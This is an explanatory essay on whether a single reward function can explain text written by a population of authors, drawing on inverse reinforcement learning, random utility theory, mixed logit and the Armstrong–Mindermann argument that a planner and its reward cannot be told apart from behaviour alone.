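Some failures disappear if acceptable policies only have to reach a threshold reward instead of the maximum. Suppose YY, YN and NY are acceptable and NN is not. A reward that adds up by position can't make all three optimal without making NN optimal too. But a reward of one point per Y gives the acceptable policies 2, 1 and 1 points and NN zero, so a threshold of one point separates them from NN, even though only YY is optimal.

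*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that one reward with one threshold can separate acceptable policies from unacceptable ones if and only if the convex hulls of the two sets have no point in common. The convex hull of a set of policies is the set of all weighted averages of their visit frequencies.

The corpus of YY and NN fails this test if we record only which token is in each position. An equal mixture of YY and NN has a Y in each position half the time, and so does an equal mixture of YN and NY. The hulls of the two pairs meet at that point, so even a threshold can't separate them.

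Several rewards, each with its own threshold, can separate the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones under a weaker condition. Miura shows that this is possible if and only if no unacceptable policy lies in the convex hull of the acceptable ones. For the corpus, the first reward can add one point for a Y in first position and subtract one for a Y in second position. The second reward can do the opposite, with both thresholds set at zero.

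| Document | First reward | Second reward | Passes both thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| YY | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| NN | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| YN | 1 | −1 | No |
| NY | −1 | 1 | No |

Miura also proves that a suitable vector of rewards always exists if all the policies are deterministic and the specification is consistent, meaning that no acceptable policy has the same visit frequencies as an unacceptable one. This is because the visit frequencies of a deterministic policy are a corner of the set of possible frequencies, and a corner is never an average of other points in the set.

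This is a weaker kind of explanation than the one we were looking for. Miura's policies only have to pass the thresholds, not maximize anything, and the construction may use as many rewards as there are policies to exclude. An author can also pass by randomizing. Someone who tosses a coin to choose between YN and NY has an expected total of zero on both rewards and so passes, although every text they write fails. The population mixture passes whenever all of its members do, because it lies in their convex hull.

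### Enlarging the state

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) reply to these counterexamples by asking what conditions a goal must meet for a reward to express it. They define a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, where a history is the full record of what an agent observed and did.

In one counterexample from Abel and colleagues, two policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Both policies produce the same histories, so under this definition no goal can rank one above the other. Similarly, a type A author never starts with N, so the corpus contains no evidence about what that author would write after starting with N.

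The counterexample with two acceptable policies violates an axiom that Bowling and colleagues add to the standard ones for rational choice. The axiom allows the preference between two possible futures to shrink by a discount factor when the same step is put in front of both, but not to reverse. In the corpus, Y is the better second token after a Y and the worse one after an N, which is a reversal if a second Y counts as the same event in both cases. Bowling and colleagues note that later work by Abel's group removes the counterexample by constructing a richer state. If the state includes the first token, "Y after Y" and "Y after N" are different events, and each can have its own reward.

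For text, the richest state is the prefix. Bowling and colleagues point out that if a preference satisfies the four standard axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which guarantee a utility u for every history, a reward that depends on the whole history always exists. It pays each token the change in utility that the token brings:

r(h, a) = u(ha) − u(h)

These differences sum over a document to the utility of the finished text minus a constant, so any way of scoring whole documents can be turned into a reward on tokens. Bowling and colleagues caution that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute such a reward.

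*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* identifies a drawback of this freedom in tree-shaped processes, which include text when the state is the prefix. Rewards in these processes can produce almost any pattern of totals, but finding the right reward takes detailed knowledge of the process, and that reward would not lead to the same behaviour in a different process.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, suggest treating a failed search for a reward as a sign that the state leaves out something the task needs. In the corpus of YY and NN, the search fails when the state is only the position, because the state leaves out the first token. Every author may want the tokens to agree, or the authors may want different things and the first token reveals who is writing. In both cases, adding the first token to the state allows the search to find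 a reward.

The repaired reward can give no points for the first token, one point for a Y after a Y, and one point for an N after an N. This matches type A's reward for the second token after a first Y, and type B's after a first N. A single agent maximizing this reward chooses a type with its first token and then pursues that type's aim. Both first tokens lead to the same total reward, so the reward doesn't explain why the agent would open with Y in 60 per cent of documents instead of 10 or 90.

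## Authors who choose with noise, and limits on what the reward may depend on

Noisy authors are easier to merge into one agent than exact maximizers, at least when there is only one choice to make. For the first token of the two-author corpus, with β set to 1, type A's reward for Y is higher than its reward for N by ln 9, or 2.20, and type B's is lower by the same amount. Together they write Y with probability 0.58, as would a single Boltzmann-rational agent whose reward for Y is higher by ln(0.58/0.42), or 0.32. For any number of authors and options, a mixture of Boltzmann-rational authors making a single choice is itself Boltzmann-rational, because the logarithm of each option's probability can always serve as the reward.

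The merged agent is close to indifferent between Y and N, although every author strongly prefers one of them. When there are several choices, we can check whether a single agent of this kind accounts for all the choices. The log-probability reward passes this check only because it can take a new value after every prefix. Most mixtures fail the check once we limit what the reward may depend on.

### Rewards that ignore earlier tokens

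Suppose the reward may depend on a token and its position, but not on earlier tokens. With β set to 1, the agent then writes each document with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. As we saw earlier, YY and NN together use the same four token rewards as YN and NY, so for any such agent

log [p(YY) p(NN) / (p(YN) p(NY))] = 0.

The left-hand side is called the interaction term. It is zero for type A, because 0.81 × 0.01 equals 0.09², and zero for type B for the same reason. For the population mixture, it is

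log(0.49 × 0.33 / 0.09²) = 2.99.

This is the difference between the two reward gaps we found earlier, 1.69 after a first Y and −1.30 after a first N. A reward can reproduce this difference only if it is higher when a token matches the previous one, as with the earlier bonus of 1.50, although neither type of author prefers matches.

How often does this happen? Let aᵢ and bᵢ be author i's probabilities of writing Y in the first and second positions. If every author ignores earlier tokens, then for the mixture

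p(YY) p(NN) − p(YN) p(NY) = Σᵢ wᵢ aᵢ bᵢ − (Σᵢ wᵢ aᵢ)(Σᵢ wᵢ bᵢ).

The right-hand side is the covariance, across authors, between what they do in the two positions. With only two types, it equals the product of the two types' shares and the differences between the types in each position, here 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.154. It is zero only if the types behave identically in at least one position. With more types, positive and negative contributions can cancel, but there is little reason to expect this in real text, where someone who writes "colour" in the first paragraph will probably write "favour" in the third.

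A small minority is enough to produce the effect. If type B authors wrote only 1 per cent of the documents, the interaction term would still be 0.58, because type A authors write NN so rarely that type B authors would account for 45 per cent of the NN documents.

Economists have the same difficulty with employment records, in which people who have been out of work are more likely to be out of work again. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, distinguishes state dependence, where a spell of unemployment itself raises the risk of another, from heterogeneity, where some people were at greater risk all along. The two-author corpus contains only heterogeneity, but a reward fitted to it describes state dependence. Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki (2019), in *Dynamic Random Utility*, argue more generally that behaviour may appear to depend on history because past choices reveal information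 about a person's utility, which can persist from one period to the next.

### Luce's rule and the near-copy

We can also require the reward to stay the same when the available options change. Choice theorists call a set of available options a menu. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that each option x has a fixed positive weight v(x), and that people choose it from a menu D with probability

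P(x | D) = v(x) / Σ_{y in D} v(y).

If v(x) is the exponential of β times x's utility, Luce's rule becomes the Boltzmann rule, which economists call the logit model. Under Luce's rule, the ratio of the probabilities of choosing x and y is v(x)/v(y), whatever other options are available. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Suppose writers can answer an invitation with either a formal reply or a plain one. Half always choose the formal reply and half the plain one. Then a second plain reply becomes available, which differs from the first by a comma. The formal writers still choose the formal reply, while the plain writers don't care which version they send and split equally between the two.

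| Reply | Two replies available | Three replies available |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Plain | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Near-copy of plain | – | 1/4 |

The ratio of formal to plain moves from 1:1 to 2:1, which no fixed set of Luce weights allows. Formal and plain need equal weights to fit the first menu, and plain and its near-copy need equal weights because writers choose them equally often. Luce's rule then predicts one third for each reply, which would mean that a third of the writers who chose formal switched because of a comma.

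The problem remains if these writers sometimes make mistakes. Suppose each writer follows Luce's rule exactly. Formal writers give the formal reply weight 9 and each plain reply weight 1, and plain writers reverse these weights. With one reply of each kind, the population still divides equally. Adding a second plain reply makes formal writers choose the formal reply with probability 9/11 and plain writers with probability 1/19. The formal reply's overall share is then 0.44, against 0.28 for the original plain reply. The ratio between them has moved from 1:1 to 1.54:1, although every individual satisfies the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

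### A distribution over utilities

The random utility model replaces the single utility with a probability distribution over many. Each time someone chooses, we draw a utility from the distribution, and the person takes the option that ranks highest under it. Only the order of the options matters, so with a finite number of options we can work with a distribution over rankings instead. *Lecture Note on the Theory of Random Utility Models* (Saito, 2019) proves that the two versions are equivalent.

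The replies fit this model. Half the writers rank formal first, a quarter rank plain first and its near-copy second, and a quarter rank the near-copy first and plain second. These shares are the same in both menus.

Unlike a reward that can change after every prefix, the random utility model rules out some behaviour. Its simplest consequence, called regularity, is that adding an option to a menu can never raise the probability that an existing option is chosen. This is because anyone who ranks an existing option first in the larger menu also ranks it first in the smaller one.

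Block and Marschak (1959), in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response*, derived a larger set of conditions. For a menu D and an option x in it, take the probability of x in every menu E that contains D. Add it if E has an even number of extra options and subtract it if the number is odd:

K(D, x) = Σ_{E ⊇ D} (−1)^(number of options in E but not D) P(x | E)

In a random utility model, K(D, x) is the share of people who rank x above everything else in D but below everything outside D, so it can't be negative. In the menu of two, K for the plain reply is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4, the share of writers who rank the near-copy above plain and plain above formal. K for the formal reply is 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, because no one ranks the near-copy first, formal second and plain last.

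Jean-Claude Falmagne proved the converse in *A representation theorem for finite random scale systems* (1978). If none of these quantities is negative, some distribution over rankings produces all the observed choices.

With four options, choice frequencies can satisfy regularity and still violate the conditions. Suppose people can end a letter with "Regards", "Cheers", "Thanks" or "Best", and we observe how often they choose "Regards" from four menus.

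| Menu | Share choosing "Regards" |
|---|---|
| Regards, Cheers | 0.50 |
| Regards, Cheers, Thanks | 0.30 |
| Regards, Cheers, Best | 0.30 |
| All four | 0.05 |

Each addition lowers the share, as regularity requires. But K for "Regards" in the first menu is 0.50 − 0.30 − 0.30 + 0.05, or −0.05. Half the people prefer "Regards" to "Cheers". When "Thanks" is added, 20 per cent of all people switch to it, and the same is true of "Best". At most 40 per cent can switch when both are added, so at least 10 per cent should still choose "Regards". Only 5 per cent do, so no mixture of people with fixed rankings can produce these shares.

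With ten options, the full test has 5,120 inequalities and requires people to choose from all 1,023 menus. Daniel McFadden and Marcel Richter found a different test that also works when only some menus are observed. According to Saito, they obtained it in the 1970s but did not publish it until 1990. Their test requires that, for any list of choices from the observed menus, the probabilities add up to no more than the largest number of those choices that a person with one ranking could make.

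For example, suppose the near-copy had raised the formal reply's share from 0.5 to 0.6. The probability of choosing plain from the menu of two (0.5) and the probability of choosing formal from the menu of three (0.6) would then add up to 1.1. But someone who ranks formal first among three replies can't prefer plain to formal, so any one ranking can produce at most one of these choices. The two probabilities can therefore add up to at most 1, and the data fail the test.

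Data that fit the model don't prove that people want different things. One person whose tastes change from day to day can produce the same probabilities, and Strzalecki notes in *Stochastic Choice Theory* (2025) that people reverse a substantial fraction of their choices when asked again, whether minutes or days later. Even a single Boltzmann-rational agent fits the model, because its choices follow Luce's rule. We get exactly that rule if we add an independent random shock from the type-I extreme value distribution to each option's utility and choose the option with the highest total. More than one distribution over rankings can also fit the same choices.

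### Mixed logit

Economists call the model of a population of Boltzmann-rational authors with different utilities a mixed logit. McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, define it as a logit model whose coefficients we draw at random from a distribution. To get the probability of a sequence of choices, we multiply the logit probabilities of the successive choices under one draw of the coefficients, then average that product over the distribution. When the coefficients can take only a few values, each value defines a latent class, so the two-author corpus is a mixed logit with two latent classes.

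The model multiplies the two token probabilities for each author before averaging over authors, so the same author chooses both tokens. This produces the interaction term without any preference for agreement. According to Train's textbook chapter on the model, mixing removes three limits of ordinary logit, which cannot represent correlation over time, holds tastes fixed, and imposes the rigid substitution that made formal writers abandon their reply.

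McFadden and Train's main theorem is that, for any population of utility maximizers meeting two conditions, some mixed logit matches the choice probabilities as closely as we like. The conditions are that utility varies continuously with the features of the options and the characteristics of the person, and that ties have probability zero. The proof approximates the true utility with a polynomial and adds a small extreme-value shock to each option. For each draw of tastes, choices then follow a logit, and the shocks can be small enough to change the probabilities very little.

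A population of exact maximizers with different utilities produces almost the same choice probabilities as a suitable population of noisy authors. If we have only choice probabilities and can choose the mixture of authors freely, then assuming that each author is Boltzmann-rational rules out very little. Assuming that one Boltzmann-rational agent with a fixed utility wrote everything rules out much more. *The Sign Estimator*, by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), accordingly treats one logit utility fitted to comparisons from a varied population as a misspecified model.

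The theorem doesn't limit the number of terms in the polynomial, and McFadden and Train acknowledge that it gives no practical guide to how many are needed. For a fixed list of options, Chang, Narita and Saito (2022), in *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models*, found the exact condition under which mixed logit can approximate every random utility model across menus. The 2026 version states the condition in terms of the features that describe each option. No option's features may be a weighted sum of the others', with weights that add up to one. The number of features must therefore be at least the number of options minus one.

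Suppose authors differ only in how much they like or dislike formality, and three replies have formality 0, 1 and 2. Each author's utility for a reply is its formality times a personal coefficient, plus a constant for that reply that is the same for every author. If the constants are zero, authors rank the replies from most to least formal or from least to most, so no one puts the middle reply first. A large constant for the middle reply allows some authors to put it first, but then none of them can put it last. No mixture of coefficients can therefore describe a population in which some people like the middle reply best and others like it least. The 2026 paper proves that adding noise doesn't solve the problem.

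The paper also applies the condition to sales data for four DVDs, each described by two features. Four options need three features to meet the condition. With only two, the usual linear model can't approximate half of the 24 possible rankings, and it can't produce much switching between certain pairs of products. In a hypothetical market where the model has these restrictions, a retailer drops a product because the model predicts that its buyers will switch to another one, but a quarter of customers leave without buying anything.

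If every menu of tokens mattered, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would need at least 49,999 features per token to meet the condition. With fewer features, no mixture of such authors can match the choices of some populations on every menu, whatever coefficients each author has.

### Menus in a corpus

In our model, however, a writer can choose from the whole vocabulary after every prefix. A corpus of tokens therefore has only one menu, so the independence of irrelevant alternatives never applies. We could say that grammar shrinks the menu after some prefixes, but the text would look the same if ungrammatical tokens were available and earned a low reward.

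Menus do vary if the options are phrases, replies or whole documents. When Twitter raised its limit from 140 to 280 characters in 2017, it made longer replies available. A newspaper's house style may require "said" and forbid "claimed", and a censor may forbid a topic. In each case, we could take two expressions that the rule allows and compare how often people choose one over the other with and without the rule.

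Such comparisons assume that the same population faces both menus. McFadden and Train make this explicit by postulating that people's tastes are settled before they receive their options. But writers often choose their menus. Someone who enjoys long sentences will avoid a site with a tight limit, so two sites with different limits differ in their authors as well as their rules. A rule change on one site gives a better comparison, if its authors don't leave in response.

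The effect of censorship on a corpus depends on when it happens. Suppose a censor forbids the document NN. If the censor deletes it after people write it, the other three documents keep their relative frequencies. If authors know about the ban in advance, each one chooses among the three permitted documents. Suppose they do so by Luce's rule, using their own probabilities from the original corpus as weights.

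| Document | Before censorship | NN deleted afterwards | Authors choose again |
|---|---|---|---|
| YY | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| YN | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| NY | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| NN | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |

An agent whose reward is the log-probability of whole documents would produce the third column if it had to choose from the reduced menu. It treats the missing third of the corpus as if typical members of the population had written it, but type B authors wrote nearly all of it. When those authors can't write NN, they write YN and NY instead. If they stop writing altogether, only type A authors remain, and the share of YY rises to 0.82.

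All three censored corpora lack NN, and the text doesn't show whether someone deleted it, the authors avoided it, or part of the population stopped writing. To test Luce's rule or the random utility model on a corpus, researchers would need other records of what the censorship rules were, when they changed, and who was writing under them.

Even the random utility model can fail such a test when every author has stable aims. Suppose a site bans the word "died", and readers begin to see "passed away" as a way round the ban. Authors who dislike seeming evasive may then stop using "passed away" as well. Removing one option has made another less common, which violates regularity. The phrase now means something different because the menu changed, so a utility that depends on the menu would describe these authors better. But if the utility may change freely with the menu, each menu can be treated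 as a separate single choice. The 2026 paper shows that such utilities can approximate any choice behaviour, even with no differences between people.

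## What could show that authors do not share a reward

One policy in one environment can't count as evidence against a shared reward. By the theorem of Cao and colleagues given earlier, any policy with full support is optimal for some reward in its own environment, and we can choose the state values v freely. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), which also credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar with the result, stresses that the ambiguity comes from the model, so a better estimator can't remove it. Evidence against a shared reward can come from policies in two environments, because a single reward has to fit both.

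### One reward in two environments

Suppose people face the same situations in both environments and choose from the same actions, but their actions have different consequences. Let T₁(s′ | s, a) and T₂(s′ | s, a) be the probabilities of the next state in each. If one reward drives both policies, with the same entropy weight λ, the theorem applies twice:

r(s, a) = λ log π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s′ | s, a) v₁(s′)

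r(s, a) = λ log π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s′ | s, a) v₂(s′)

Subtracting one equation from the other removes the reward:

[v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s′ | s, a) v₁(s′)] − [v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s′ | s, a) v₂(s′)] = λ log [π₂(a | s) / π₁(a | s)]

We can observe everything on the right. The unknowns are the state values on the left, so n states and k actions give nk linear equations in 2n unknowns.

In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) assume that both policies are optimal for one reward and ask when this system has a unique solution. Adding the same constant to every reward never changes behaviour, so the solution can be unique only up to a constant. They prove that it is unique in this sense exactly when the matrix of coefficients has rank 2n − 1, the highest possible for n states. Cao and colleagues had found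 an equivalent condition that is harder to check. Rolland and colleagues found the maximum rank, 35, in all 100 randomly generated cases with 18 states and five actions.

Rolland and colleagues' proof assumes that a solution exists. Without that assumption, the system becomes a test, because if no state values solve it, no single reward produced both policies. This test is an inference from their result, not something they propose. Cao and colleagues come close, since their theorem for two environments concludes that a consistent reward either doesn't exist or is unique up to a constant. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) state in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* that, for experts who differ only in how much they discount the future, no reward fits if and only if adding the observed log-probabilities to the matrix as an extra column raises its rank.

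Almost all pairs of policies fail the test. It has nk equations with a rank of at most 2n − 1, so a pair must satisfy at least nk − 2n + 1 conditions to pass. That is one condition when there are two actions, and 55 in the random cases above. Two policies with no reward in common would satisfy them only by coincidence.

### A columnist with two readerships

Suppose a columnist writes one column a week, either blunt or mild, for readers who are either calm or angry. At a magazine, the readers are equally likely to be calm or angry next week, whatever the columnist writes. On a forum, a blunt column leaves readers angry and a mild one leaves them calm. Let λ be 1 and the discount factor be 0.5.

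At the magazine, bluntness has no consequences, so the log-odds of a blunt column equal its advantage in immediate reward. On the forum, the log-odds also include 0.5 × (v₂(angry) − v₂(calm)), the discounted change in future value from angering the readers. This term doesn't depend on the readers' current mood, so if the authors share a reward, moving to the forum must multiply the odds of a blunt column by the same factor in both moods. The system has four equations and rank three, so this is the only condition it imposes.

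The table gives the probability of a blunt column, with two possibilities for the forum.

| Readers' mood | Magazine | Forum, first case | Forum, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Angry | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

In the first case, the odds fall from 4:1 to 1:1 with calm readers and from 1:1 to 1:4 with angry ones. Both fall by a factor of four, so the policies pass. Solving the system gives a reward, up to a constant, of 3.69 for a blunt column to calm readers, 2.30 for a mild column to calm readers, and zero for any column to angry readers. This columnist enjoys being blunt and also wants calm readers, but these wishes conflict on the forum.

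In the second case, the odds fall by a factor of four with calm readers and stay the same with angry ones. No reward that depends on the mood and the column can produce both policies. With 100 columns for each mood in each outlet, the two changes in log-odds would differ by 1.39, with a standard error of about 0.43, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. But 400 weekly columns take nearly eight years to write, and this is the smallest possible version of the test.

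### What a failure depends on

A failed test counts against the shared reward only if the other assumptions are right. Suppose angry forum readers ignore the column and are as likely as not to be angry next week. The odds should then stay the same when readers are angry, and some reward does fit the second case. A researcher who misunderstood the forum would wrongly reject a shared reward. Skalse and Abate consider it unrealistic to expect an error-free model of human behaviour, and they cite experiments in which wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward.

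Yao and colleagues show that a test for a shared reward can also pass with the wrong discount factors. They simulated experts who shared a reward but had different discount factors, then treated those factors as unknown. In one small domain, two experts passed the test under every pair of discount factors the researchers tried, and about 40 per cent of the resulting rewards transferred poorly to new tasks. With a third expert, only the true discount factors passed.

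The test also needs the entropy bonus. Exact maximizers always pass, because the zero reward fits them in every environment.

Finally, the result depends on which variables we allow in the reward. So far the reward has depended on the readers' current mood and the column, but the columnist may also care how readers react. At the magazine, the average reward for a blunt column is then halfway between its reward if readers are calm afterward and its reward if they are angry. On the forum, only the second reward matters. We can therefore choose the first to give the magazine average any value we need, and do the same for mild columns, so every pair of policies is consistent with a shared reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* includes a general theorem of this kind. If the reward may depend on the outcome, then wherever an action's consequences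 differ between two environments, a reward that fits the first environment can have any average value in the second. Researchers would have to decide which variables to allow before they saw the data.

### News that authors cannot change

Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state includes an exogenous variable, we can't identify the reward no matter how many experts we observe, even if the variable behaves differently in each environment. They call a variable exogenous if its next value depends only on its current one, and not on the agent's actions or the rest of the state. Suppose we add ten points to every reward the agent gets while the variable has a certain value. The agent can't change when the variable takes that value or for how long, so the bonus raises its total reward without affecting its choices.

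Reporters have no control over much of the news they cover. A reporter can't cause or prevent an earthquake, so adding ten points to the reward for everything written in an earthquake week would not change the coverage. From the wording of articles, we could learn what reporters prefer to write once an earthquake has happened, but not whether they dread earthquakes or welcome them as a good story, even if we compared reporters in many countries. The log-probability reward is higher for the word "earthquake" if the corpus comes from a year with many earthquakes, although the authors' preferences may be the same as in any other year.

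A topic the author chooses is different, because choosing it is an action. A columnist who could write about either an earthquake or a tax reveals something about their reward by picking one.

We can sometimes refute the claim that authors share a reward even when we can't identify the reward. Suppose columns don't affect the readers' mood on the forum either, and forum readers are just angry more often than magazine readers. Bluntness then doesn't change the readers' mood in either place, so a columnist with one reward must behave the same way in both whenever the readers' mood is the same. The rank of the system falls from three to two, which leaves the reward less certain. But it also adds a condition on the policies, which both cases in the table now fail.

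Restricting the reward's form can make it identifiable. Rolland and colleagues simulated a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies for reasons outside its control. With 400 states, identifying the reward required a rank of 799, but the actual rank was 552. The firm's true reward was a weighted sum of its output, existing capital and new investment. When they allowed only weighted sums of these quantities, they recovered the weights exactly. To do the same for text, someone would have to list in advance the features its author might care about.

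### Which uses tolerate which ambiguities

An ambiguous reward may still be good enough for its purpose. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* defines data as sufficient for a use if any two rewards that fit the data equally well give the same result in that use.

Doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best, but it makes a noisy agent choose the better options more consistently. The scale of the reward therefore matters for a system that has to reproduce people's behaviour, but not for one that only maximizes the reward. Potential shaping is harmless for both, provided that the environment stays the same. A noiseless ranking of complete texts is enough to find the best text, but it doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another, so it can't determine whether a safe text is better than one that readers might either love or hate.

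Predicting behaviour under new conditions requires knowing the reward much more precisely. The Lucas critique of economic policy evaluation applies here. In Cao and colleagues' terms, an action's value combines its immediate reward with the value of the situation it leads to, and a new economic policy changes where actions lead. To predict how people will respond, we have to separate the two parts, which we can do by observing behaviour in two sufficiently different environments. Rolland and colleagues give the example of a tax on financial transactions, whose effects depend on investors' preferences for trading.

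For example, suppose the columnist in the first case also writes for a third outlet, where readers become angry after half of the blunt columns and none of the mild ones. A model that copied the columnist's behaviour at the magazine would predict a blunt column with probability 0.80 for calm readers and 0.50 for angry ones. The reward recovered from the magazine and the forum together predicts 0.66 and 0.32.

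We can sometimes predict behavior well without fully identifying the reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that if observing an expert in a third environment would reveal nothing more about the reward, then every reward that fits the first two environments also gives the right policy in the third. They tested this with agents crossing a grid in a wind they couldn't influence. The reward was never identifiable, but four experts, each facing a different distribution of winds, were enough to train an optimal agent for a new distribution. Similarly, we might predict how reporters would cover a year with more earthquakes without knowing how they feel about earthquakes.

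Other researchers have studied which environments to observe. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, shows that a small number of environments is enough if the experimenter can choose them freely. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example of two grid layouts where a reward learned in one works in both, but a reward learned in the other may not. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, describes a method that first observes an expert in every available environment, then repeatedly picks the environment expected to give the most new information. In the paper's experiments, this method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable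 reward.

These methods assume that a shared reward exists and then try to find it. Villin and colleagues define their environments to share the expert's reward, and *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does the same for the two environments it studies. To test whether authors share a reward, we would have to check that assumption first.

### Testing people who write

The token environment never varies, since adding "the" to a prefix produces the same longer prefix in a diary as in a newspaper. If the discount factor and λ are also the same, each reward has only one optimal policy, so two policies pass the test for a shared reward only if they are identical. Type A and type B authors have different policies, so they fail unless we let them differ in something besides their reward. But a doctor who explains a disease to a child and then to a colleague would also fail,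 despite wanting to be understood both times. A reward on tokens alone can't capture that goal, because whether an explanation is understood depends on the reader.

Cao and colleagues show that one environment can sometimes be enough to identify the reward if the agent faces a deadline and the reward stays the same as the deadline approaches. The agent then chooses differently in the same situation when it has less time left, which reveals how it values the future. This doesn't help with documents of fixed length, because the same prefix always leaves the same number of tokens to write.

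Useful variation has to come from the circumstances in which authors write. The same author may write for different audiences, or in different media, such as letters that get a reply in a week and chats that get one in seconds. Penalties can also change, such as when a forum starts suspending people for insults. Rolland and colleagues note that their results apply to a single expert in a changing environment, if the expert adapts to the changes and keeps the same reward.

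To run the test, researchers would need texts labelled by author and setting, with records of what followed each text, such as replies, sales or suspensions. The records would have to cover the kinds of text the author seldom writes, since the author may avoid them because of their consequences. The same situations and options would have to occur in both settings. Almost every long prefix occurs only once, so researchers would first have to sort texts into a few kinds, such as blunt and mild, and count how often the author chose each. A forum archive with usernames, dates, votes and moderators' decisions comes fairly close to meeting these requirements.

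Pooled text without labels seldom supports such a test, because different people may write in different settings. Suppose the magazine and the forum each publish a different writer every week. Some writers are blunt 90 per cent of the time and the rest 10 per cent, and none of them responds to the readers' mood. If half the magazine's writers and a quarter of the forum's are the blunt kind, then in either mood 50 per cent of the magazine's columns and 30 per cent of the forum's will be blunt.

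The odds fall from 1:1 to 3:7 in both moods, so the pooled policies pass the test. Every writer strongly prefers one style and ignores the readers, but the reward that fits the pooled policies describes someone who is indifferent between blunt and mild columns and dislikes angry readers. Author labels would reveal the mistake, because they would show that each writer is equally blunt in both places and that, within each place, one kind of writer is blunter than the other.

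## Telling different aims from different skill, patience and error

Author labels let us measure how each person writes, but two people who write differently may still want the same thing. Type A authors write Y nine times in ten and type B authors one time in ten. We gave them opposite rewards because the Boltzmann standard assumes that people choose better options more often. An agent with a negative β chooses worse options more often. If we allow negative β, type B can have the same reward as type A, one point per Y, with β = −ln 9.

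A negative β is plausible because people make systematic errors. For example, a German speaker may write "eventually" to mean "possibly", because the German word for "possibly" is *eventuell*. They want to be understood, like everyone else, but regularly pick the wrong word.

Carelessness causes a similar problem. Suppose a third author writes Y 60 per cent of the time. This author may want Y about a fifth as much as type A does, or may want it just as much but choose less carefully, because only the product of β and the reward affects the choices.

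### Planners and rewards

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward and a planner. The planner is a function that takes a reward and returns a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer who knows the policy perfectly still has to work out which planner and which reward produced it.

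For any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward at all. Three simple pairs always fit. For an author who always writes YY, they are:

| Planner | Reward for Y | Reward for N | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | The author always gets what they want |
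| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | The author always picks what they like least |
| Indifferent: ignores the reward | 0 | 0 | The author wants nothing and writes YY anyway |

The log-probability reward is a noisy version of the greedy pair, since its agent never needs to look ahead.

Observing people in more environments doesn't solve this problem. The two equations we used to test the columnist still hold if we reverse the signs of the reward, the state values and λ. So instead of enjoying being blunt and wanting calm readers, the columnist could just as well dislike both and reliably choose badly. A machine that acted on the wrong reward could do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann quote a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that whatever policy a machine follows, its shortfall under some reward is at least half the largest possible.

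Preferring simple explanations gives us little reason to reject the three pairs in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A short instruction to run the planner on the reward gives the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. We can build each pair in the table from the policy with a few short instructions, so all three are nearly as simple as any pair that fits. Reversing a pair takes only two minus signs, so simplicity can't separate a person's reward from its opposite either.

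They also conjecture that the pair we would consider reasonable is more complex than these, because it would have to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Cultures also differ in what they judge rational, and individuals change their minds about it. Choosing a reasonable pair therefore adds information that the policy doesn't contain.

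This conjecture matters because pairs that are "nearly as simple" as each other can still differ greatly in probability. If each extra bit of program halves a pair's prior probability, a pair that is 20 bits shorter is about a million times more likely. Suppose someone applied a short planning method to a short reward, as a Go program does. The shortest description of their policy might then be to run that planner on that reward. The greedy and indifferent pairs would need that description plus some extra instructions, so the true pair could be the shortest. Its opposite, which negates both the planner and the reward, would be longer by only two minus signs. The true pair is much less likely to be the shortest for people, because their biases need a long description.

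Armstrong and Mindermann answer several proposed repairs:

- We could penalize slow programs. The greedy pair is slow because it runs the policy once for every possible action, which for text could mean 50,000 times per token. But the indifferent pair is as fast as the policy, and the greedy pair is too if the planner can read the reward's code.
- We could limit the complexity of the planner alone or the reward alone. This doesn't help, because each pair in the table has a trivial planner or a trivial reward.
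- We could require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. This excludes the pairs in the table, but not a person who is indifferent in some situations and greedy in the others.

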